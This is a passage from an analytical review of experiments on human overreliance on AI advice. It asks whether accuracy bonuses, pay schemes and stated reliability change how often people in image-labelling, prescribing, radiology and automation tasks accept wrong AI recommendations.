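This is a known difficulty when combining percentages from several studies. The medical review *Cardiovascular Events After Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy* transformed its data partly because percentages close to 0 or 100 can otherwise get too much weight. In *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, Nyaga and Arbyn (2024) also object to treating variances estimated from the data as exact, which makes results look more certain than they are.

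The acceptance rates show signs of such distortion. With the any-image bonus, the overall rate is 13.0 percent, which is lower than the rate for each of the three types of image (15.4, 17.7 and 29.7 percent). An ordinary average can't be lower than all the numbers that go into it. If we weight the three types equally, people accepted about 48 percent of answers without a bonus, 21 percent with the any-image bonus and 33 percent with the low-confidence bonus. The drop is smaller than in the published figures, especially for the low-confidence bonus, but it is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

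Most of the drop in acceptance occurred on images where the AI was right or where people did no better than the AI. On images where the AI was wrong and people could have done better, acceptance was already low. The corrected statistics give only modest evidence that the low-confidence bonus reduced it further, and the reduction under the any-image bonus could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing to solve and giving the AI's answer

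On images that people find hard but the AI gets right, the any-image bonus cut acceptance from 73 to 30 percent. Yet accuracy on these images was 81 percent without the bonus and 84 percent with it. This is puzzling, because people should have done much worse on them when they worked alone.

This probably happened because many people chose to solve the image and then picked the label the AI had just shown them. The AI was right on all these images, so every correct answer matched its label. Without a bonus, people accepted the AI's label 73 percent of the time and chose to solve the image but gave the same label another 8 percent of the time. With the any-image bonus, these figures were 30 and 54 percent, and with the low-confidence bonus they were 52 and 35 percent. The total share of answers matching the AI's rose slightly in both bonus groups, although people formally accepted its label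 less often.

People offered a bonus were also suspiciously accurate when they chose to solve these images. People were right about 30 percent of the time without a bonus, 77 percent with the any-image bonus and 73 percent with the low-confidence bonus. These figures are approximate because they combine separately weighted averages. People without a bonus may also have chosen to solve mainly when they disagreed with the AI, which would lower their score on images where the AI was right. Even so, a few extra pence probably didn't make people so much better at recognizing distorted images.

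Holstein and colleagues measured how often people chose to solve the task without the AI but gave the AI's answer, which they call gaming. Across all images, the rate was 17.3 percent without a bonus, 45.4 percent with the any-image bonus and 31.8 percent with the low-confidence bonus. Some participants openly described doing this. One said they would take the bonus if they were fairly sure of an answer and the AI's answer matched it.

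Some of these matches are honest. People who solve an easy image themselves will often agree with the AI, which is presumably why the rate was 17.3 percent even when there was nothing to gain. The AI's label may also help people really recognize what is in a noisy image before they answer. But an answer that depends on this help isn't independent, even if the person is sincere.

The payment rules encouraged copying. Someone who trusted the AI could double their pay for a right answer by taking a few seconds to press "solve" and click on the same label. According to the paper, copying brought no advantage under the low-confidence scheme, but this is true only of images without a bonus. Where the bonus applied, copying a right answer earned 9 pence, compared with 3 pence for accepting it.

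The other measurements fit this explanation. People with the any-image bonus finished slightly more images than people without a bonus, and the two groups' ratings of mental workload were almost identical. If people with the bonus had solved most of the images alone, they would probably have worked more slowly and found the task more demanding.

With the equally weighted acceptance rates, people either accepted the AI's answer or chose to solve but gave its answer on about 65 percent of images without a bonus, 66 percent with the any-image bonus and 64 percent with the low-confidence bonus. This assumes that the gaming rates are shares of all images. If they are shares only of the images people chose to solve, the totals are lower but still within about 3 points of each other. With the published acceptance rates, which give more weight to people who rarely accepted, the total falls in the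 bonus groups, though by much less than acceptance does.

### What the bonus buys

The any-image bonus mainly changed which button people clicked. When the AI was wrong and people could have done better, this bonus lowered acceptance by about 7 points but did not raise the share of right answers, so most of the extra answers people submitted as their own must have been wrong. Holstein and colleagues do not report how many of them repeated the AI's mistake, which one would need to know to tell whether overreliance fell.

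The low-confidence bonus may have been more useful, since people who could earn it seemed to do better on the images where the AI was wrong. If the gain is real, the money may explain only part of it, because the offer also draws attention to the AI's low confidence. A plain warning might do that for free. An experiment could test this by showing some people the warning without the bonus.

People who could earn this bonus rated their workload about 0.4 points higher than the no-bonus group, whose average was 4.2. They also finished fewer images, an average of 23.6 compared with 25.4, though that difference could be due to chance. Based on the published averages alone, they gave about 15.4 right answers in five minutes, while people without a bonus gave about 16.3. An employer who cares about the total amount of correct work might therefore prefer to pay no bonus.

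Paying the bonus only when the AI's confidence is low also requires reliable confidence ratings. In this experiment, the researchers had adjusted the ratings to match how often the AI was right. If an AI's confidence rating were high when its answer was wrong, people would get no bonus on the tasks where they most need a reason to check.

Both schemes paid people according to the button they pressed because the researchers could not see their effort. An employer could prevent copying simply by hiding the AI's label until people have given their own answer, and paying the bonus only for that first answer. But people would then have to attempt every image without advice, including those on which the AI is much better than they are, so the employer would lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

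## Pay schemes and AI advice in medical decisions

The people who sorted images for Holstein and colleagues could earn more by choosing "solve" and copying the AI anyway. Doctors face a similar problem, because their pay often depends on how much they do rather than on whether they are right. But they also have years of training and reasons other than money to avoid mistakes, so they may respond to pay differently from online workers.

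### One medicine or two

In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024), 120 medical students in Wuhan acted as doctors and each answered 20 questions from China's medical licensing exam. One question described a 54-year-old woman with an overactive thyroid and a racing heart, and listed five medicines. Students knew that only one was right, but they could prescribe two. The researchers counted every prescription of two medicines as overtreatment.

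Students first answered alone. They then saw which medicine GPT-4 had recommended, with a short explanation, and answered again. A random draw determined whether the first or second answers counted for pay, and students got no feedback until the end.

The researchers paid 40 students under each of three schemes: flat pay, pay that rose with the number of medicines, and pay with penalties for wrong or unnecessary ones. Under every scheme, each answer also determined a donation to a charity for sick children, which stood in for the patient's welfare. The amounts are in yuan:

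| Answer | Flat pay | Volume pay | Penalty pay | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right medicine only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Right medicine and a wrong one | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| One wrong medicine | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two wrong medicines | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties did not always discourage overtreatment. Under the penalty scheme, a student who added a second medicine earned 3 yuan more if it was right and lost 1.5 yuan if it was wrong, so adding any medicine with more than a one in three chance of being right raised the student's expected earnings. The donations imply the same threshold, so when a student was unsure which of two medicines was right, prescribing both could also be best for the patient.

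These are the results, in percent of answers:

| Pay scheme | Right medicine only, alone | Right medicine only, with AI | Right medicine included, alone | Right medicine included, with AI | Two medicines, alone | Two medicines, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 41.1 | 64.3 | 56.3 | 77.3 | 24.3 | 16.0 |
| Volume | 24.3 | 45.3 | 67.3 | 82.5 | 58.1 | 42.9 |
| Penalty | 48.3 | 69.1 | 66.1 | 77.5 | 26.0 | 9.8 |

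Without advice, students on penalty pay prescribed exactly the right medicine 48 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for students on flat pay. The penalty-pay students' prescriptions included the right medicine about 10 percentage points more often, but these students were about a year further into their studies. Once the researchers controlled for ability and other characteristics, the 10-point difference shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

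With AI advice, the accuracy gap between pay schemes almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI makes how doctors are paid less important. A simpler reading is that nearly all the final answers included the AI's medicine, so they were about as accurate as the AI under any pay scheme. The gap in exactly right answers shrank less, from 7 points to 5, because students on penalty pay more often dropped the second medicine once the AI had named one.

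### How often the AI was wrong

The researchers told students that the AI was right 73.93 percent of the time, based on more than 800 evaluations. If the 20 questions were typical, the AI was wrong on about five of them. The paper does not report separately how students responded to right and wrong advice, but its other figures limit what those responses could have been.

Students left the medicine the AI recommended out of only 3.5 percent of their final answers. About 38 percent of their first answers did not include it, but they added it or switched to it in roughly nine in ten of those cases. If the AI was wrong 26 percent of the time, students must have followed at least 87 percent of its wrong recommendations, even if every recommendation they rejected was wrong.

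Penalties don't seem to have helped students reject wrong AI advice. Under penalty pay, 22.5 percent of final answers lacked the right medicine and 3.2 percent lacked the one the AI recommended. So in 19.3 to 22.5 percent of answers, students missed the right medicine and prescribed a wrong one that the AI had recommended. The same calculation for flat pay gives 18.0 to 22.7 percent, so the rates were probably close. But with 40 students in each group, chance could hide a difference of several points.

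Most of this deference was sensible. In a practice round with one medicine per question, students got about 54 percent right, so they had good reason to prefer the advice of an AI that was right 74 percent of the time. Under the accept-or-solve rule, no accuracy incentive should make such a person work alone. Students also worked out an answer before they saw the advice, which makes it harder to argue that they followed it to avoid that work, though they could still save the effort of checking it.

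### Practicing physicians

The students always answered alone first, so some of their improvement could have come from having a second try. According to the 2024 registration of *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, a follow-up with physicians avoided this by giving AI advice to only some of them under each of the same three schemes. All the physicians answered 20 questions in their own specialty and 20 in another.

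*AI Support Reduces Unnecessary Treatment and Improves Accuracy*, a healthcare management site's summary of the published study, reports results for 196 physicians. When the AI recommended a medicine, physicians became 26 to 28 percentage points more likely to prescribe it, depending on the pay scheme. The advice influenced them more in areas they knew less well. It also made them 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose the best medicine.

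Among students, advice reduced overtreatment most under penalty pay and improved accuracy most under flat pay, but among physicians it reduced overtreatment most under flat pay and improved accuracy most under penalty pay. This difference makes it hard to generalize from either group about which pay scheme works best with AI advice. The published averages also combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether penalties made physicians better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

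### An accuracy bonus for radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested an accuracy incentive on radiologists doing something close to their normal job. The 227 participants read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

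The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The researchers randomly offered some of them a chance to win a $120 bonus, with more accurate estimates giving a better chance. They set up the lottery so that about 30 percent of the participants in a pilot would win.

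These results are for patients whose clinical history the radiologists did not see. Error is the gap between a radiologist's estimate and the specialists' verdict, and distance is the gap between the radiologist's estimate and the AI's. Both are in percentage points.

| Measure | No bonus, no AI | Bonus, no AI | No bonus, with AI | Bonus, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
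| Distance from the AI | 22.3 | 22.9 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| Seconds per patient | 156 | 153 | 167 | 151 |

The bonus did not make radiologists more accurate or lead them to spend more time on each patient. When they worked without the AI, it is unlikely to have reduced their average error by more than about 2 points or added more than about 20 seconds per patient. The students in Nairobi, by contrast, took 39 percent longer when they could earn a month's income.

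Radiologists with the bonus may have relied on the AI somewhat more. When shown its predictions, they moved about 2 points further toward them than radiologists without the bonus did, a difference that is statistically significant on its own. But a joint test of all the bonus's effects on distance from the AI was not significant (p = .17), so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it resembles the result of the apartment-price experiment, where performance pay also increased the use of advice.

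Agarwal and colleagues do not report the bonus's effect separately for cases where the AI was misleading, so their experiment can't show whether the bonus changed overreliance. They do find that radiologists generally gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of what people usually mean by automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds the same tendency in its own experiment. A bonus that increased reliance could improve the decisions of people who give the AI too little weight.

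### Why professionals may not respond

The radiologists may already have been doing their best. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same scans for real patients. Agarwal and colleagues report that a separate group of 33 radiologists in Vietnam, who took part without pay, performed almost as well as the others. That is true of their probability estimates, but their decisions about whether to treat or follow up matched the specialists' verdicts only 68 percent of the time, compared with 76 and 79 percent in the two paid groups. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work unpaid, so this gap could reflect different habits at the Vietnamese hospitals.

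The bonus was also small compared with what radiologists can earn by working faster. Suppose the lottery drew a number at random from a range that gave the average participant a 30 percent chance of winning. The chance depended on the average squared error, which falls by 19 percent if every error shrinks by a tenth. That would raise the chance of winning to about 43 percent. The increase is worth about $16, or about 27 cents per case for the 60 cases most participants read. The researchers paid the companies between $7.50 and $13 per case, and a case took less than three minutes. At similar rates, a radiologist with other scans waiting would give up at least $2.50 of income by spending an extra minute on one of these cases. The effort-based account doesn't predict that anyone would spend that minute for 27 cents.

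Professional skill did not reliably protect people from bad advice here. Among the Wuhan students, those who did better in the practice round were not clearly more likely to leave the AI's medicine out of their final answer. The radiologists could examine every X-ray themselves, yet advice made their estimates worse when they had been confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace part of the problem to how radiologists combine evidence. If a radiologist and the AI both notice the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's opinion adds less than it would if it came from a separate test. The radiologists behaved as if the two opinions were independent, so they partly counted the same shadow twice. People paid for accuracy have a reason to avoid this mistake, but they can still make it without noticing.

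### Pay that rewards something else

Pay schemes can also reward doctors for making worse decisions. Suppose a Wuhan student on volume pay thinks a second medicine has a 10 percent chance of being right. Prescribing it earns the student a certain 2 yuan and lowers the expected donation by 1.4 yuan. When working alone, students on this scheme prescribed two medicines 58 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent on the other two schemes. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute 57 percent of the overtreatment under volume pay to money.

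AI advice reduced this overtreatment but didn't eliminate the effect of the pay. Students on volume pay still prescribed two medicines 43 percent of the time. They gave exactly the right answer 19 percentage points less often than those on flat pay, a slightly larger gap than before the advice. Yet 97.6 percent of their final answers included the AI's medicine, the highest share of the three groups. They could follow the advice and still earn more by adding a second medicine, so overtreatment can't be detected from their follow rate.

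Such incentives can be powerful outside experiments with students. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes a study in which Currie and colleagues had actors visit doctors in China and report symptoms of a viral throat infection, which antibiotics can't treat. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85 percent of visits when they could profit from the sale, but in only 14 percent when the actors said they would buy their medicine elsewhere. The study did not involve AI, but a chatbot's advice against antibiotics would probably not have had as large an effect.

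Payment for AI can create a similar problem. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* warns that paying hospitals each time they use an AI tool may lead to overuse, because software can process many more patients at little extra cost. A hospital would then earn more by running the tool more often, whether or not anyone checked its output carefully.

### Evidence from hospitals

Large field studies now show how doctors' use of AI changes over time, but they don't isolate the effect of pay. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, and 12 percent by the second year.

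This could reflect growing overreliance, or radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, but diagnostic speed stayed about the same, so there is no clear sign that they were rushing. The number of deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of whether radiologists accepted more false alarms. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none.

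A registered trial, *How Incentives affect physicians' AI-assisted Decision Making*, varies both AI information and a financial incentive among physicians who give online consultations. The incentive is the prospect that the patient will come for an in-person visit, so it rewards winning a patient rather than diagnosing correctly.

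## Whether the results point to saved effort or mistaken belief

The hospital records can't show why radiologists came to reject fewer flagged clots. Experiments that vary pay are supposed to reveal such reasons, because a bonus for accuracy should have a larger effect on people who are saving effort than on people who think the algorithm's judgment is better than their own.

By that standard, the maze results support the effort-based account, because a larger bonus reduced overreliance, and the annotation results support the belief-based account, because a bonus had no effect. But this reading assumes that a bonus fails only when people trust the advice and works only by making them try harder, and both assumptions are doubtful. Different causes can produce the same data, which economists call an identification problem.

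### Why a bonus might do nothing

A bonus can reduce overreliance only if it is worth more than the effort of checking, people can find the mistakes, and they know what earns them money. If an experiment finds no effect, one or more of these conditions may not have been met, so participants may still have accepted the advice to save effort.

The radiologists' bonus was probably too small, and the people who judged hotel reviews had no reliable way to spot a fake. The film questions suggest that people can also overlook a payment rule. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the incentive led people with the AI to decline more questions only when each question came with a reminder of the incentive. This evidence is weak because other things changed along with the reminders, and the incentive improved accuracy no more with reminders than without them.

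Even people who notice a raise may not work harder for it. *A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control* (Kool and Botvinick, 2014) applies the economics of working hours to mental effort. A higher wage makes work more rewarding, but it also lets people earn as much as before with less work, so the theory doesn't predict whether a raise alone will make them work more or less. It makes a clear prediction only if the experimenter also adjusts fixed pay so that the same amount of work still brings the same total income.

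In one of their experiments, people divided 40 minutes between an easy task and a demanding one that required remembering faces. Only the demanding task paid, in M&M's. A week or two later, the researchers halved the wage and gave each person enough candy up front to make up the difference. The 18 people in the final comparison could have worked and earned exactly as before. Instead, they spent 29 percent more time on the easy task and ended up with 6 percent less candy. People therefore weigh mental effort against pay, as the effort-based account requires. Most advice experiments probably pay too little for anyone to ease off because they have earned enough, but someone who works on Prolific until they reach a daily target might.

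### Other reasons a bonus might work

A person who learns that a right answer now earns 50 cents instead of 1 cent may take the increase as a sign that the AI is about to make more mistakes. The bonus would then reduce overreliance by lowering the person's opinion of the AI, as higher stakes do in Wang, Lu and Yin's model.

Higher stakes can also make people cautious, so that they reject more advice of every kind. The published results on mazes and film questions don't rule this out. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the money came with feedback that exposed the chatbot's mistakes.

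Extra effort can change beliefs too. If a bonus gets someone to check an answer and they find a mistake, they will probably trust the next answer less, whatever the bonus. People who never check don't learn about the mistake. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which covers three studies with 2,691 people, describes a similar feedback loop. People who had already used AI during a session were more likely to use it again, and their mistaken beliefs about how much time it saved became more entrenched.

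### Doubt, skill and stakes multiply

Effort and belief are hard to separate partly because they affect the same calculation. Let p be the chance, in a person's own estimation, that the advice is right. Let d be the chance that checking corrects an error if there is one, which covers both noticing the error and finding the right answer. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × (γ + β) > cost of the check

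The left side is the expected gain from checking, and γ + β is the stakes. With stakes of 20 cents and d at 0.5, checking is worth 0.5 cents to someone who thinks the advice has a 95 percent chance of being right and 4 cents to someone who thinks it has a 60 percent chance. This difference in belief raises the value of checking as much as an eightfold increase in the stakes would.

The table shows the stakes that would justify a check costing 1 cent.

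| Believed chance that the advice is right | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 cents | 5 cents | 25 cents |
| 80% | 6 cents | 10 cents | 50 cents |
| 95% | 22 cents | 40 cents | $2 |
| 99% | $1.11 | $2 | $10 |

Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 95 percent chance of being right, with d at 0.5 and 20 cents at stake, and accepts a wrong answer without checking it. They would have checked if the stakes had been above 40 cents, checking had cost less than half a cent, or they had thought the AI was right less than 90 percent of the time. So it is equally true that they were saving effort and that they trusted the AI too much.

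The same arithmetic shows how a bonus can mislead an experimenter. If doubling the stakes to 40 cents also makes this person suspicious, so that their estimate drops from 95 to 90 percent, the value of checking rises from 0.5 to 2 cents. The higher stakes and the change in belief each double the value, but the experimenter would see only their combined effect.

The value of d varies greatly between tasks. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations of an AI's output reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), participants' ratings of their own ability to verify results fell from 86 percent for simple problems to 59 percent for complex ones, but on one problem, 94 percent of those who consulted an AI trusted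 its output. Paying for accuracy would have little effect on people who believe an answer and don't think they could check it.

People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this choice for workers who review an AI's output. Suppose each five minutes of checking catches about 63 percent of the errors that remain. The best amount of time is then

checking time = 5 × ln(error rate × cost of an error / 5)

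where ln is the natural logarithm and the cost of an error is in minutes. The formula applies when it gives a positive number, and otherwise checking isn't worthwhile. Doubling the stakes adds as much checking time as doubling the error rate that the worker expects. A worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does will let through ten times as many as a well-informed worker, and it would take a tenfold increase in the stakes to make up for this.

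By the paper's calculation, such a worker saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who is ten times too suspicious loses only about 7 minutes. Too much trust therefore makes work faster but less accurate. Low stakes have the same effect, so working speed alone is not enough to tell which was responsible.

### What a well-informed person would overlook

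Rational inattention is a more general economic theory of when people look closely. It assumes that paying attention takes effort. People start with a belief, then choose what to find out and how thoroughly, and the effort depends on how much of their uncertainty they remove. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use this theory to model a person who effortlessly receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine.

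The paper's *Electronic Companion* derives how often such a person picks each option. Applied to whether to accept advice on a question with two possible answers, its formula implies that a person who thinks the advice is probably right will look into it only if

stakes > k × ln(p / (1 − p))

where k is the price of attention. If k is 10 cents, someone who gives the advice a 60 percent chance of being right starts to look into it at stakes of about 4 cents. At 95 percent, the stakes have to reach about 29 cents. The formula also gives the share of wrong advice that people with different beliefs would accept:

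| Believed chance that the advice is right | Stakes of 10 cents | Stakes of 20 cents | Stakes of 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 19% | 3% |
| 80% | 100% | 53% | 7% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Two careful experimenters could study the same person, the one in the bottom row, and draw different, misleading conclusions. One compares 10 cents with 20, finds no effect, and concludes that people trust the AI. The other compares 20 cents with 40, finds a large effect, and concludes that people were saving effort. Differences in stakes and in what people believed about the AI could therefore produce much of the mix of null and sizeable effects in real experiments. But the model assumes that people can always learn more if they pay enough attention, which wasn't true of the fake reviews.

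Boyacı and colleagues also find that a machine can make people think harder, especially when time pressure or other tasks leave them little attention to spare. This can happen when someone would otherwise have gone with a first guess, but the machine's output gives them enough reason to doubt it that checking is worthwhile. The time people spend with an AI's advice is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

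In this model, machine input always improves a person's overall accuracy, although it may increase some kinds of error, such as false positives. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that if there are just two possible states of the world, such as a patient having a disease or not, advice can't make decisions worse on average, whatever the choices and payoffs. They judge decisions only by their payoff, leaving out the effort that went into them.

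With three states, advice can make decisions worse. In one of their examples, treatment slightly helps a low-risk patient, harms a patient who should not have it, and greatly helps a severely ill one. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding. The doctor has no mistaken belief about the advice, but it can make them sure enough to stop investigating, even though investigating would have led to better decisions.

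The result for two states suggests a test that doesn't require varying pay. That result assumes that people know how reliable the advice is and use it sensibly. If advice lowers accuracy on a two-answer task, averaged over both right and wrong advice, at least one of those assumptions is false, and saving effort can't be the whole explanation. Lower accuracy when the advice is wrong doesn't show this by itself, because well-informed people will also accept some wrong advice.

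*Human-AI Complementarity* comes close to such a case. As its fact-checking raters gained practice, assistance that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. The AI was right about 87.7 percent of all sentences, but about a much smaller share of the difficult ones the researchers gave to people. Raters who judged the AI by its overall accuracy would have trusted it too much on those. The raters may also have been bad at combining its evidence with their own, as the radiologists were. The test applies less directly to the film questions and reasoning puzzles, which have many possible answers.

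### Accountability without money

Researchers can give people a reason to avoid mistakes without paying them, by telling them that they will have to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They concluded that people followed wrong instructions both because they didn't take other information into account and because they believed the aid had better judgment.

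Other results are less consistent. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people anyway. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they were not held accountable.

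The checking rule would predict a result like this if the students had noticed how often the aid failed. The worse aid is twice as likely to be wrong, so the same increase in stakes adds twice as much to the value of a check. But the sample was small, and accountability may also have made the students suspicious of the aid.

### When people know the aid is less reliable

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments that test more directly why people follow wrong instructions. In one, students monitored a simulated flight display while using a joystick to follow a moving target. Some had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always correct. On average, they followed 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions.

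These students can't have thought the aid was more accurate than the gauges, since all of them correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate. They even underrated the aid, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were right when 94 percent were. They probably followed the wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges. This fits the effort-based account, especially since the moving target also needed their attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for attention.

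But errors were also related to students' beliefs. Students who thought that following the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions, as did those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task. Both correlations were about 0.6. The link between errors and the aid's perceived reliability is less clear. Skitka writes that people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but in the table of correlations, higher perceived reliability goes with more errors.

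In another experiment, Skitka tested three kinds of training on 144 students. Students who learned that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.8 of six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must verify them followed 3.3, but this difference could be due to chance. Students who also learned about the errors people tend to make with such aids followed only 2.6. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect. Ordering people to make an effort therefore seems to have worked less well than explaining why it was needed.

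Skitka then tested whether people overlook other information or see it and discount it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with a failing engine. The computer indicated that one engine was failing, and the gauges indicated the other. The students made 18 choices, with each source right 90, 80 or 50 percent of the time and the nearest airport either close or far away. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. The distance to the airport, which determined how dangerous a mistake would be, made no difference. The accept-or-solve rule also predicts this, because under that rule stakes matter only when one option takes more effort than the other.

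Skitka concludes that people who follow wrong instructions have usually failed to check other information, rather than discounted it. The scenarios alone can't establish this. The students could read the gauges without effort and knew exactly how reliable the computer was, so they had no reason to save effort and could not have been mistaken about its reliability. The scenarios are better evidence against the idea that people prefer a computer even when they know it is no more reliable than the alternative.

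### Overreliance when everyone has money at stake

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found overreliance in an experiment where participants' choices affected their pay. Participants followed AI advice in uncertain situations even when it contradicted the available information or their own judgment, and this often harmed them and others.

*Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), by the same researchers, outlines an earlier version of the experiment. A player either keeps a sum of money or gives it to a partner, in which case it triples. The partner then keeps everything or returns half, which is 1.5 times the original sum. Giving the money away therefore earns the player more on average than keeping it only if the partner has more than a two in three chance of returning half. In one round, the player receives advice based on the partner's past decisions. A control group plays without advice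 to show what people would do on their own.

Saving effort is a weaker explanation here than in the maze task, because people had already seen information that contradicted the advice and could have acted on it with little more effort. They may have thought the AI was better at interpreting that information. The experiment shows that overreliance can persist when money is at stake, but because it didn't vary the stakes, it can't show whether more money would make a difference.

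### An experiment that could separate the accounts

To separate the accounts, an experimenter needs to control both what people can earn and what they believe about the AI. *Counting the Bandages* points to experiments that vary the stakes or tell participants the AI's error rate. Doing both at once would be more informative. Suppose people have either 20 cents or $1.60 at stake on each question, and know that the AI is right either 60 or 95 percent of the time. If checking corrects half of all errors, a check is worth:

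| Stakes | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 4 cents | 0.5 cents |
| $1.60 | 32 cents | 4 cents |

The checking rule predicts that the two groups for whom a check is worth 4 cents will check equally often, although one has eight times as much at stake. If pay made little difference at either level of reliability, but the stated reliability made a large difference, the belief-based account would look much stronger. If people with more at stake checked more and overrode more wrong advice without changing their opinion of the AI, that would favor the effort-based account.

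Before and after the task, the experimenter would have to ask participants how accurate they think the AI is and how accurate they think they are themselves, because some won't believe the stated figure. Paying for accurate estimates would encourage honest answers. Participants could watch a coin flip determine their pay, so that the bonus doesn't suggest something is wrong with the AI. They should also have to click to see the evidence for each recommendation, so that the experimenter knows who checked.

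An experiment should include some questions that are easy to check and others that are nearly impossible to check. If a bonus makes people reject more advice on questions they can't check, it has made them cautious or suspicious. Groups that answer both kinds of question without advice, at both levels of pay, would provide the baselines.

Several studies have some of these features. Skitka's scenarios stated reliability and varied the level of risk, but they involved no money and no checking work. The Clemson trial measures beliefs and whether people look at the AI's answer, but it keeps the AI's reliability fixed and varies the stakes much less.

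The full experiment would be expensive. It has eight groups with advice and four without, and detecting a small effect would require 400 people in each, or 4,800 in total. In the groups whose AI is actually right 95 percent of the time, each person would also have to answer 40 questions to see two wrong recommendations.
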